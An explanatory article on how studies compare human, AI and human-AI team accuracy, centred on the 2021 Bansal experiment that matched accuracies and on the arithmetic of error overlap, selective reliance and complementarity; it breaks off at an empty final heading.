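# Matching human and AI accuracy in studies of human-AI teams

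## What it means to match a human and an AI on accuracy

Human-AI decision-making is the study of how well people decide when an AI system advises them. A radiologist might read a scan with a classifier's diagnosis beside it, or a judge might see a predicted risk of reoffending before a bail hearing. Much of this research is about whether the person and the AI together get more cases right than either would alone, which depends on how accurate each is alone. Researchers therefore often test the pair at matched accuracy, meaning that they pick the task or adjust the AI so that the two start out about equally accurate.

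### The usual experiment

A participant looks at a case, sees the AI's suggestion, and gives a final answer, which may differ from the AI's. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed over 100 papers on decisions of this kind. The tasks included predicting reoffending, diagnosing disease, approving loans and answering law-school admission questions. Experimenters who wanted full control used artificial tasks, such as choosing medicines for imaginary aliens. Such tasks suit participants with no training, but the results may not carry over to real applications.

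*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the team's score usually measures how well a person decides with an AI's advice.

Judging the team's score requires the person's score without the AI and the AI's score without the person, both on the same cases. Vaccaro and colleagues included only experiments that reported all three scores. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024) note in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* that researchers who show that people do better with an AI often don't report whether the team also did better than the AI alone.

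Measuring the AI's accuracy only requires running it on the cases. To measure the person's, researchers either have a separate group work without the AI or have the same people answer twice. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, collected seven clinical comparisons that used the second method, in which clinicians gave a diagnosis unaided, then saw the AI's output and made a final decision. When the same people answer twice, researchers can tell for each judgement whether the person's first answer, the AI's output and the final decision were right, whereas with separate groups they mostly have averages to compare.

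A human or AI tested "alone" sometimes has help from another computer system. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), an experiment on managing stock, the human-only participants and the AI-only language model both started from the recommendations of a conventional optimisation algorithm. The team scored 0.534, against 0.484 for the better of those two baselines. This is a real gain, but over a person who already had the algorithm's help.

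### Augmentation and complementarity

Standalone accuracy is the share of cases that a person or an AI gets right working alone. The accuracy gap is the difference between the person's standalone accuracy and the AI's on the same cases. Suppose a person gets 60% right alone, an AI gets 80% right alone, and the person gets 75% right with the AI's advice. The accuracy gap is 20 points.

The team scores 15 points higher than the person alone. This is augmentation, which requires only that the team beat the person, whether or not it beats the AI. The team still scores 5 points lower than the AI, so it does not achieve complementarity, which requires it to beat both. Vaccaro and colleagues and Campagner and colleagues call complementarity "synergy", while Hemmer and colleagues call it "complementary team performance".

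Real results fairly often resemble the invented example. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) lists the accuracy of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI on each of fifteen cancer cases, and the averages are close to those in the example. The knee and spine results come from Campagner and colleagues.

| Cases | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
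| Invented example | 60% | 80% | 75% | Augmentation only |
| Fifteen cancer cases | 53% | 80% | 67% | Augmentation only |
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | Augmentation only |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | Complementarity |

The X-ray study is the one where the person and the AI started with nearly equal accuracy, and the team scored 9 points higher than the better of the two. The study was small, with seven orthopaedists and twelve images. A narrow gap was evidently not enough to let the radiologists reading knee scans beat their AI. They started only 4 points behind it and finished 3 points behind.

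### Error overlap, room for gain and selective reliance

The accuracy figures for a person and an AI don't show which cases each gets wrong. Over 100 cases in the invented example, the AI makes 20 errors and the person makes 40. If the person is also wrong on all 20 of the AI's errors, someone choosing between the two answers can never improve on the AI. If the person is instead right on all 20, with both accuracies unchanged, someone who always chose the better answer would score 100%.

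Error overlap is the degree to which the person and the AI are wrong on the same cases. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measure it as the correlation between the person's errors and the AI's errors across all cases. Hemmer and colleagues trace differences in errors to two sources. One member may have information that the other lacks, as when a radiologist has talked to the patient and the model has only the image. Or they may process the same information differently, since a model can detect variations in an image that are too slight for a person to notice.

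Room for gain is the share of cases that only the weaker member gets right. It is the most a team can add to the stronger member's score by choosing between the two members' answers. Hemmer and colleagues give an example of 25 decisions, of which the AI gets 13 wrong, the person gets 15 wrong, and both get the same 5 wrong. The person, who is the weaker member, is therefore right on 8 of the 13 decisions the AI gets wrong, so the room for gain is 8 in 25, or 32%. When there is little room for gain, even good judgement about the AI can add little to the score. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) found that teams beat both members by only about 3 to 4%, and attributes this to how few cases only one member could handle.

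The ceiling applies when the team chooses between the person's answer and the AI's. A person can also reach an answer that neither gave at first, and Hemmer and colleagues count the 5 shared errors as potential for that kind of gain. In their example, a radiologist suspects a malignant tumour, the AI reports no cancer, and together they conclude that the tumour is benign. Something similar happened with the spinal X-rays, where the final decision was right in 10 judgements that the person and the AI had both got wrong. It was also wrong in 16 that both had got right, so on balance departing from both initial answers slightly lowered the team's accuracy.

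How much of the room for gain a team uses depends on selective reliance, which means following the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Reliance can be seen only where the human and the AI disagree. In Campagner and colleagues' knee-scan data, the AI was right and the radiologist was initially wrong in 284 judgements, and the radiologists switched to the AI's answer in 46 of them (16%). The AI was wrong and the radiologist was initially right in 223 judgements, and the radiologists switched in 21 (9%). They relied on the AI selectively, but very little. The room for gain was about 14 points, so a team that always chose the right answer when either member had it would have reached roughly 95%. The actual team reached 77% because the radiologists mostly kept their first answer.

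Many authors instead use the term "appropriate reliance", and usually set a stricter standard. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) apply the term to individual cases in which a person follows the AI after first being wrong, or ignores its bad advice after first being right. Campagner and colleagues require people to accept most correct advice and reject most wrong advice. The radiologists met the second condition but fell far short of the first.

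### Why the comparison is with the better member

A team that is 75% accurate makes five more errors per hundred cases than an AI that is 80% accurate. If accuracy were all that mattered, a hospital or a court would do better to let the AI decide. By the same reasoning, if a person scores 90% alone and 85% with the AI's advice, the advice is lowering accuracy and the person should work without it. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that most people who discuss the potential of human-AI systems implicitly expect the team to beat both the human alone and the AI alone, because otherwise they would use whichever of the two is better.

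Another reason is that a team can outperform the person alone without any judgement about the AI. Suppose the person in the example has no idea when the AI is right and copies its answer on a randomly chosen three quarters of the cases. The expected score is three quarters of 80 plus one quarter of 60, or 75%, which accounts for the whole 15-point augmentation. Random copying can never raise expected accuracy above the higher of the two standalone accuracies. To exceed that, the team has to resolve disagreements better than chance would, or find answers that neither member had. Augmentation by a strong AI therefore shows that people took some of its advice, while complementarity also shows that they, or the procedure they followed, used it well.

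Ferrario and colleagues point out that the standard is relative, so a poor doctor with a poor AI can meet it and still be wrong most of the time. Applying it also requires the correct answers, which nobody has when the decision is made. And because the result is only a yes or no, it doesn't measure how large the gain was or how much of the person's time it took.

### Why keep a person involved anyway

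The law sometimes forbids using the AI alone. Article 22, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rest solely on automated processing, with exceptions such as decisions necessary for a contract. The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, disregard or override their output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically on a machine's output. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex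 III and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) found that several new US state laws on health insurance allow an insurer to use AI to assist its work but not as the sole basis for denying care. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) has a similar effect without mentioning AI. It requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial on grounds of medical necessity individually, and not to rely solely on recommendations from any other source.

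Where the law forbids using the AI alone, its 80% accuracy is unavailable, and the relevant comparison is between the human's 60% and the team's 75%. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a useful measure for these situations. It can also be the right measure where an institution wants someone to answer for the outcome, since accuracy scores don't measure accountability, and a doctor or judge who takes advice from an AI remains accountable for the decision.

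Accuracy also counts every error the same, including rare errors that do great harm. Suppose that the team in the example catches one tumour that the AI would have missed, but adds six false alarms that a second test clears up. The team is now 5 points less accurate than the AI, but many patients would still prefer it. The psychologist Paul Meehl called such exceptions "broken leg" cases. A formula may predict a man's weekly trip to the cinema very well, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg can make a better prediction.

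Giving a person the final decision does not guarantee that they will catch the AI's errors. In one of the fifteen cases in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, the AI called a cancer benign with high confidence. People working alone recognised the cancer 86% of the time, compared with 46% for people who had the AI's answer. The AI's advice seems to have kept many participants from catching the sort of error that a human check is supposed to stop. This is a single case, so it is limited evidence of how often this happens.

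### Two ways to bring the scores level

Matched accuracy is a study condition in which the accuracy gap between people and the AI is close to zero. Researchers can look for a task on which people and an existing AI already score about the same, or they can select cases or change the AI until the scores are about equal. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) selected cases on which their AI scored about as well as people. Researchers can also simulate an AI by writing its answers themselves, which lets them set its accuracy at any level.

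Matching applies to overall accuracy. A person and an AI who both score 75% may fail on the same quarter of the cases, which leaves no room for gain from choosing between their answers, or on entirely different ones, which leaves room for a gain of up to 25 points. A close match also doesn't show how the person will choose when the two disagree. It does remove a large advantage on one side, which matters because Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams on average did better than their better member when the person was stronger and worse when the AI was stronger.

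Researchers disagree about the practice because a gain at matched accuracy may be a real benefit of people and AI systems working together that a large difference in accuracy would have hidden. The gain may also result from the matching and disappear when the same people work with an AI that hasn't been adjusted to their level.

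## The 2021 experiment that matched accuracies on purpose

Bansal and colleagues designed an experiment around matched accuracy to study AI explanations. They released it as a preprint in July 2020 and presented it in 2021 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. An AI can highlight the words that led to its answer or give a short justification in a sentence or two, and many researchers hoped this would help people tell good advice from bad. Several studies had already reported that people decided more accurately when the AI gave explanations. Bansal and colleagues reviewed seven of them and noticed that in every one, the AI alone would have done better than the person and AI together.

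### Seven studies in which the AI beat the team

| Task | Measure | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews, first study | Accuracy | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews, second study | Accuracy | 60.4% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Guessing income category | Accuracy | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting loan defaults | Rescaled Brier score | 0 | 1 | 0.682 |
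| Predicting low blood oxygen in surgery | AUC | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Estimating house prices | Average error | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

The Brier score grades probability forecasts, and here it is scaled so that people alone score 0 and the AI scores 1. AUC measures how well risk scores separate patients who develop a problem from those who don't, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The seventh study, which used the trivia game quiz bowl, reported no exact score for the AI but described it as better than top players. Where a paper contained several experiments, Bansal and colleagues took the one in which people and the AI were closest, so the table, if anything, understates the gaps.

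The first row comes from Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018). Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, had to tell genuine TripAdvisor reviews from fakes that other workers had written. People alone did barely better than chance, while a simple classifier based on the words in each review got 87% right. Explanations that didn't reveal the classifier's answer helped only slightly. Showing the answer raised people's accuracy by about 21% in relative terms. Adding a statement that the machine was about 87% accurate increased the gain to about 46%, bringing the team's accuracy to 74.6%.

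Lai and Tan found that people accepted the classifier's correct answers somewhat more often than its incorrect ones. But Zhang, Liao and Bellamy pointed out in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) that the explanations and accuracy statements had made people accept both correct and incorrect answers more often. Because the classifier was much more accurate than the people, that alone was enough to raise people's scores.

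Bansal and colleagues gave two possible reasons why no team in the seven studies had outperformed the AI alone. First, the AI was so much more accurate than the people that they may have had few chances to correct it, since a much weaker person is likely to be wrong on nearly everything the AI gets wrong. Second, the design of the collaboration may have limited the teams. If an AI doesn't show how sure it is of an answer, a person has little basis for deciding when to trust it, and may end up trusting it always or never.

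Some months earlier, Zhang and colleagues, who ran the income study in the table, had tried to make people perform about as well as the AI. Their participants guessed from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. To raise their accuracy, the researchers gave them 20 practice cases and showed, beside each attribute such as age or occupation, how many people in ten with that attribute earned more than $50,000. They also drew cases evenly from across the AI's range of confidence, which lowered its accuracy from 84% to 75%. People still reached only 65%, and Bansal and colleagues called the match "borderline 'comparable' at best".

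When Zhang and colleagues showed participants the AI's confidence, participants followed the AI more often on the cases where it was confident, but their final answers became no more accurate. The researchers suspected this was because people and the AI made errors on many of the same cases, since the cases the AI was unsure about were also hard for people.

### Choosing reviews and questions to bring the scores level

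Bansal and colleagues had decisions such as diagnosis and bail in mind, but thought a large controlled trial on those would be hard to run and raise ethical problems, so they chose three tasks that online workers can do with little training. In two, participants judged whether a review was mostly positive or mostly negative. One of these used beer reviews and the other used Amazon book reviews. The third task used multiple-choice questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which have four options and require logical reasoning but no legal knowledge.

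The researchers first ran pilots with 50 workers per task, in which unassisted workers got 87% of beer reviews, 85% of book reviews and 67% of LSAT questions right. For each review task, they then picked 50 reviews on which their AI scored 84%, or 42 right and 8 wrong. They gave the AI equal rates of false positives and false negatives, so that it wasn't biased towards calling reviews good or bad. They also kept only unambiguous reviews, because nobody can score an answer when the correct one is in dispute. Since they chose the reviews to produce the 84%, it doesn't estimate the AI's accuracy on beer or book reviews in general.

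The researchers took 20 LSAT questions from a preparation book, after checking that the questions were hard to find online and absent from the AI's training data. The AI answered 13 correctly, or 65%. On all three tasks, the AI's accuracy was within 3 percentage points of the pilot participants' accuracy.

One group of participants on each task worked alone. A second saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. The other groups saw an explanation as well, which came in several forms:

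- Highlights on the words that most supported the AI's answer.
- Highlights for both possible answers, so that the reader also saw the evidence against the AI.
- An "adaptive" version, which showed evidence for both answers only when the AI's confidence was low.

The researchers designed the adaptive version after a pilot in which highlights supporting only the AI's answer made people more likely to follow it, even when it was wrong. One researcher also highlighted phrases by hand for another group, in case the automatic highlights were poor. On the LSAT, every explanation was a short argument written by a person, because the researchers found no automated method that could produce reasonable explanations.

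The study had 1,626 participants, of whom 566 worked on beer reviews, 552 on book reviews and 508 on the LSAT. Each condition ended up with about 100 people. Bansal and colleagues write that 35% of the 508 LSAT participants passed the screening and finished, which would be fewer than 180 people, but they also report 100 in each of five conditions. Most likely, 508 is the number who finished.

The researchers set the pay so that copying the AI would not be the best strategy. Each correctly classified review earned 5 cents, with an extra 50 cents for a score above 90% or a dollar for a score above 95%. Someone who copied the AI would score 84% and get neither bonus. The LSAT task had lower bonus thresholds of 30%, 50% and 85%, so copying the AI, which scored 65%, would earn a bonus but not the largest one.

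Participants also learned after each review whether they had been right, so over 50 reviews they had a fair chance to work out when to trust the AI. Doctors and judges seldom get feedback so quickly, and some never learn whether a decision was right.

### What the teams scored

On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence averaged 89% accuracy, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people working alone. Bansal and colleagues report complementarity in every assisted condition on all three tasks. For books and the LSAT, they give the team's gain as a percentage of unassisted people's accuracy, so the 20.1% gain on the LSAT would take someone from 60% to about 72%, rather than to 80%.

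| Task | People in the pilot | AI on the chosen items | Team's relative gain over unassisted people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beer reviews | 87% | 84% | about 9% |
| Book reviews | 85% | 84% | 2.2% |
| LSAT questions | 67% | 65% | 20.1% |

The researchers report significance tests only between assisted groups, not between any team and the AI alone. They base their claim of complementarity on averages and their confidence intervals. The missing test hardly matters for beer reviews, where the team scored 5 points higher than the AI. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 5 points and the group had more than 90 people, so the standard error of the team's average is about half a point. But all the scores come from one set of 50 reviews. Whether the lead would hold on other reviews depends on how typical those 50 are, and recruiting more participants wouldn't settle that.

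Much of the gain could have come from a simple use of the confidence scores. In both sets of reviews, the AI made 7 of its 8 errors on the 25 reviews where it was less confident. Someone who copied its answers on the other 25 would get 24 right. If they then judged the 25 where the AI was less confident unaided, with the 82% accuracy that people averaged on beer reviews, they would get about 89% right overall, which is what the team scored. This calculation assumes that people find the reviews where the AI is less confident no harder than the rest.

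Some participants did describe a rule like this. Bansal and colleagues analysed 409 written answers about how people had used the AI. Ninety mentioned its confidence, and 24 of those gave a cut-off below which the participant was likely to distrust it. The cut-offs averaged 83% for beer reviews and 89% for book reviews.

No form of explanation significantly improved accuracy on any task compared with showing only the AI's confidence. On beer reviews, people who saw highlights for the AI's answer scored 88%, one percentage point below those who saw only its confidence, and the difference was not significant. Hand-picked phrases did no better than automatically selected ones. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

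In the hotel-review study, the same tendency would have looked like a success, because a participant who copied every AI answer would have gone from 51% to 87% accuracy. On beer reviews, copying every answer would have moved the average person only from 82% to 84%. When people and the AI are about equally accurate, agreeing with it more often raises their scores very little, so an explanation has to improve their judgement to raise their scores. This is a good reason to match accuracies even if a researcher doesn't care whether the team beats the AI.

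The experiment is weaker evidence that matching itself produced the complementarity. All three tasks had matched accuracy, so there was no condition with a wide gap for comparison. The only comparison is with the seven earlier studies, which differed in their tasks, their AI systems and often what people saw. Bansal and colleagues also tried to fix both suspected causes at once, by narrowing the gap and showing the AI's confidence in every assisted condition. Either change might have been enough, or the bonuses and feedback might have helped.

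### Why book reviews gained least

In the pilot, human and AI accuracy were closest on book reviews, 1 point apart, yet that task had the smallest gain. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to overlap between human and AI errors. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, many of the items the AI got wrong were easy for most people, and people did poorly on items it got right. On book reviews, the AI's errors correlated much more strongly with people's, so there were fewer cases where one could make up for the other's mistakes.

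Participants seem to have noticed this. In their written answers, 11% of those working on LSAT questions said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% on beer reviews and 30% on book reviews. One person working on book reviews followed the AI's advice for a few rounds, got two answers wrong, and from then on read every review carefully and decided alone.

A later reanalysis, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), found that unassisted people's accuracy in the main study differed from the pilot. It rose from 85% to 88% on book reviews and fell from 87% to 82% on beer reviews. The AI was therefore 4 points less accurate than people on books and 2 points more accurate on beer. Neither gap is large, but people made fewer errors on book reviews, so an AI had fewer to correct.

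A relative gain of 2.2% over 88% is about 2 points, so the book-review team scored roughly 90%. The team was comfortably ahead of the AI but only narrowly ahead of people working alone, and the narrow lead most needed a significance test. If individual scores varied as much on books as on beer, the standard error of that lead would be about 1 point, and a 2-point lead would be borderline significant.

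Berger and colleagues also report that an unassisted person and the AI disagreed on 30% of beer reviews and 22% of book reviews. With only two possible answers, exactly one of the two is right whenever they disagree, so these rates and the standalone accuracies determine the room for gain, which is about 14 points on beer and 9 on books. If the errors had been unrelated, it would have been about 13 and 10. The overlap in errors differs in the direction that Bansal and colleagues describe, but more than half of the difference in room for gain seems to arise because the stronger member made fewer errors on books (12 in 100, compared with 16 on beer). These are rough estimates from rounded figures.

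The beer team gained only 5 of a possible 14 points over its better member, and the book team only about 2 of a possible 9. Berger and colleagues used the same data to simulate a different procedure, in which a person and the AI answer separately and a second unassisted person decides whenever they disagree. On book reviews, this scored about 2 points higher than people who had seen the AI's advice, while on beer reviews there was no clear difference. The procedure takes a second person's time on every disagreement, but the book-review result suggests that the way people received the advice limited that team's accuracy, which was the other cause Bansal and colleagues had suspected in the earlier studies.

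The researchers had doubts about their decision to show the AI's answer before participants had thought about the item. This order makes independent judgement difficult because people tend to anchor on the first opinion they see. Showing the advice only after participants had given a first answer might avoid this, but it would take somewhat longer.

### Equal accuracy and different errors

Bansal and colleagues wrote that "comparable accuracy does not guarantee complementary partners," and gave the book reviews as their example. They thought an ideal pair would share as few mistakes as possible, and suggested training an AI with that in mind.

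Making different mistakes may also not be enough for people to benefit much from an AI's help. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), panels of three people scored 62.5% and the AI 65.3%, a gap about as small as those in the 2021 experiment. Their errors differed enough that accuracy could have risen by more than ten points, but the AI's assistance changed people's accuracy by only a few points and sometimes lowered it.

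The researchers also did not think matching was necessary. They say in a footnote that a much weaker partner can still help if its errors are independent of the stronger partner's, because it may catch some of the other's mistakes. They started with equal partners because they expected gains from a much weaker partner to be harder to observe. They argued that if explanations couldn't produce complementarity between equal partners, they would be even less likely to do so when one partner was far more accurate.

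The researchers also warned that their results might not apply to experts making high-stakes decisions. Some participants said the highlights let them read reviews faster, but the researchers measured only accuracy, so the scores don't reflect this benefit.

The AI systems are also old. The researchers used RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, and trained it further for each of the three tasks. In 2020 such a model could get 65% on LSAT questions and roughly match online workers. Across the nine datasets in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was more accurate than people by an average of 19 points.

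## Why a smaller accuracy gap makes gains easier

Simple arithmetic supports Bansal and colleagues' expectation that a gain is harder to observe when one partner is much weaker. It also shows that a team can choose fairly well between the human's answer and the AI's and still score below the AI.

### Four kinds of case

When a person and an AI each work through the same cases alone, either both get a case right, only the person does, only the AI does, or neither does. Let u be the share of cases that only the person gets right, and v the share that only the AI gets right. The person's standalone accuracy is u plus the share that both get right, and the AI's is v plus that same share, so the accuracy gap is the difference between u and v.

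Assume that the team only ever chooses between the two answers. It will then be right whenever both members are right and wrong whenever both are wrong, so its choices affect the score only in the u and v cases. If the AI is stronger, the most the team can add to the AI's score is u. If the person is stronger, the most it can add to the person's score is v. Room for gain is the smaller of the two, which can also be written as:

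room for gain = (u + v − accuracy gap) / 2

Let u + v be the share of cases that exactly one member gets right. For a given u + v, the room for gain is largest when both members are equally accurate, and it shrinks by 1 point for every 2 points of accuracy gap. If u + v is 30%, the room is 15 points at equal accuracy and 5 points with a 20-point gap. With a 30-point gap there is no room, because the stronger member is right in every case that only one member gets right.

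In practice, u + v changes with the gap, since a weaker person makes more errors and so usually disagrees with the AI more. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and the person's errors are independent of the AI's, so the person is equally likely to be wrong whether the AI is right or wrong. If the person's accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, u + v rises from 32% to 44%, and the room for gain shrinks only from 16 points to 12. The gap has a larger effect on how well the person has to choose.

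### The skill bar

Let p be the chance that the team keeps the person's answer when only the person is right, and q the chance that it takes the AI's answer when only the AI is right. Both equal 1 if the team always chooses correctly, and 0.5 if it chooses by tossing a coin.

Suppose the AI is the stronger member. Compared with letting the AI decide alone, the team gains p × u by keeping the person's right answers and loses (1 − q) × v by passing over the AI's right answers. It beats the AI only if the gain is larger than the loss, which means:

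p / (1 − q) > v / u

The left side is the probability that people keep their own answer when only they are right, divided by the probability that they keep it when only the AI is right. The right side is the skill bar, which depends only on what the person and the AI each get right alone. When the person is more accurate than the AI, the roles swap, and q / (1 − p) must exceed u / v.

When people and the AI are equally accurate, the team gains if p + q is above 1. This happens whenever people are more likely to follow the AI when it is right than when it is wrong, so even slightly selective reliance produces a gain. The gain is (p + q − 1) times the room for gain. When there is an accuracy gap, slightly selective reliance may not be enough.

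Campagner and colleagues prove that a team achieves complementarity exactly when the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where the team sides with the person against it. They call this condition Human Correction. The proof assumes that the AI is more accurate than the person and that the team always keeps an answer that both members gave.

Researchers often report p and q under other names. The two rates correspond to a two-part measure from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023). According to the definitions reproduced in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), p is "relative self-reliance" and q is "relative AI reliance". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, counted nine studies that used the first and ten that used the second. The two rates alone can't show whether a team beat its better member,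 because the same p and q may be high enough for one team but too low for another.

### The same choices with and without a gap

The table shows 100 cases, first with the person and the AI both at 80% accuracy, then with the person at 60% and the AI still at 80%. Both scenarios use p = 0.7 and q = 0.6, with errors assumed to be independent.

| Kind of case | Both at 80%: cases | Team right | AI 80%, person 60%: cases | Team right |
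| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 64 | 64 | 48 | 48 |
| Only the person right (u) | 16 | 11.2 | 12 | 8.4 |
| Only the AI right (v) | 16 | 9.6 | 32 | 19.2 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 84.8 | 100 | 75.6 |

At equal accuracy, the team scores 4.8 points higher than either member. When the person's accuracy is 60%, the team scores 4.4 points lower than the AI, even though the person chooses between answers as well as before. With these values of p and q, people are 1.75 times as likely to keep their own answer when only they are right as when only the AI is right. For the team to beat the AI, that ratio must exceed 1 at equal accuracy, but 32/12, or 2.67, when the person is at 60%.

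Augmentation, the team's gain over the person working alone, is larger when the accuracy gap is wider. The person at 60% gains 15.6 percentage points from the AI's advice, while the person at 80% gains 4.8. A researcher who compared teams only with unaided people would conclude that the unequal pair worked better together.

If the AI is still 80% accurate and errors are still independent, a team with this p and q achieves complementarity when the person's standalone accuracy is between about 70% and 88%. The two accuracies therefore don't have to match exactly, at least when the person chooses this well.

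When the person and the AI are equally accurate, only the sum of p and q matters, so the person can favour either their own answers or the AI's without changing the result. Someone with p = 0.4 and q = 0.9, who defers to the AI much more readily, would also reach 84.8%. With the stronger AI, however, the same person would reach 81.6%, slightly more than the AI alone. People can therefore partly make up for an accuracy gap by deferring more, as long as they still keep enough of their own right answers, but many favour their own answers instead.

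### The bar in real data

Campagner and colleagues had clinicians answer before and after seeing the AI's output, so p and q can be calculated from the counts. In four of the seven comparisons, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians and the team did not beat it.

| Cases | p | q | Skill bar, v / u | Reached, p / (1 − q) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knee MRI scans | 0.91 | 0.16 | 1.27 | 1.08 |
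| Heart tracings (ECGs) | 0.86 | 0.41 | 2.08 | 1.45 |
| Colonoscopy videos, bleeding | 0.85 | 0.37 | 2.11 | 1.34 |
| Small-bowel videos, inflammation | 0.85 | 0.34 | 1.35 | 1.29 |

In every row, p and q add up to more than 1, so the clinicians were relying on the AI selectively. With the same p and q and no accuracy gap, all four teams would have been more accurate than either member alone, though only barely for the radiologists reading knee scans. This assumes that the clinicians would choose in the same way with an equally accurate AI, and they might not. The AI was also simulated in all four comparisons, so the bars may not be typical of real systems.

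Berger and colleagues report similar averages from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. Only the AI was right on 21% of cases and only the person on 13%, so a team would beat the AI only if p/(1 − q) were above about 1.6. It was 1.2, because people kept their own right answer 80% of the time (p) but took the AI's right answer only 34% of the time (q). A team with these averages would score 3 to 4 percentage points below the AI. If the 34% of cases that only one member got right were split evenly between the two, the same rates would put the team about 2 points above both. The gain would be small because p and q add up to 1.14, only slightly more than the 1 needed for any gain.

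### When equal accuracy isn't enough

Equal accuracy lowers the bar to 1, but the team still has no room for gain if the person and the AI are wrong on exactly the same cases. High accuracy also leaves little room, since the most it can be is 5 points when both are right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, the room is 4.75 points. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.6, the gain would then be 1.4 points, which a small experiment could easily miss.

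Overlap also makes a small gap matter more. When the AI is stronger, v is u plus the gap, so the bar can be written as:

skill bar = 1 + accuracy gap / room for gain

The same formula holds when the person is stronger. With a 4-point gap, the bar is 1.25 if the room is 16 points, but 3 if the room is only 2 points. Whether a study's accuracies are close enough therefore depends on how much the errors overlap. That overlap may partly explain why the book-review task in Bansal and colleagues' study produced so little gain.

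### Complementarity potential

Hemmer and colleagues measure what a team could gain in a slightly different way. Their "complementarity potential" is the distance between the stronger member and a perfect score. Where answers are simply right or wrong, it equals the stronger member's error rate. They divide it into two parts:

- The "inherent" potential, which comes from the stronger member's errors that the weaker member gets right. For right-or-wrong answers, this is the room for gain.
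- The "collaborative" potential, which comes from the cases that both get wrong.

The total complementarity potential depends only on the stronger member's accuracy. How it divides between the two parts depends on the weaker member's accuracy and on how much the two members' errors overlap. A team can therefore have a large complementarity potential but almost no room for gain.

The "complementarity effect" is a team's actual gain over its stronger member. When the AI is stronger and the team only chooses between the human's answer and the AI's, this effect equals p × u minus (1 − q) × v, which must be positive for the team to clear the skill bar.

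The measure also works for numerical estimates. In the cases where the weaker member's estimate is closer than the stronger member's, the inherent potential is the average amount by which it is closer. In one experiment, Hemmer and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of 15 houses with advice from an AI whose average error was about $163,000. Some participants also saw a photograph of each house, which the AI did not have.

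| | Without photographs | With photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People's average error alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Inherent potential | $42,995 | $61,970 |
| Team's average error | $160,095 | $148,009 |

Only the participants with photographs beat the AI by a statistically significant margin. The photographs narrowed the accuracy gap by more than half, but they also gave people information that the AI lacked, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. A team estimating prices can also settle on a figure between the person's estimate and the AI's, which the choosing model doesn't allow.

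Another of their experiments held accuracy nearly constant and varied the overlap. Participants identified what was in 15 distorted photographs, and alone they were wrong about 30% of the time. Each participant had advice from one of two AI systems, both wrong on 4 of the 15 images (26.7%). The researchers trained one system in the ordinary way and used people's answers in training the other, to make it more likely to get the images that people found hard right.

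| | Ordinary AI | AI trained to differ from people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Room for gain | 6.4 points | 24.8 points |
| Share of the room that teams used | 58% | 89% |
| Team's error rate | 24.7% | 14.6% |
| Gain over the AI alone | 1.9 points | 12.1 points |

The room for improvement was about four times as large with the specially trained AI, but the gain was six times as large. Participants kept far more of their own right answers, perhaps because this AI made its mistakes on images that people found easy and could be sure about. The researchers chose the 15 images so that the two systems would score the same. On the full test set, the specially trained AI had a higher error rate (34% versus 27%), so the experiment isolates the effect of overlap between human and AI mistakes but leaves out the accuracy lost in reducing that overlap.

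Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proposes a much stricter standard, under which a team must beat the better of its two members' answers on each case. He proves that a team that only chooses between those answers can never meet this standard, whatever the accuracy gap, because always choosing the better answer would only match it. Ferrario suggests that the standard may suit high-stakes decisions. The better member is still the more practical comparison, though, because a hospital can decide to use only the AI or only the doctor, but it can't adopt a policy of using whichever is right on each case.

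### A small gain at matched accuracy

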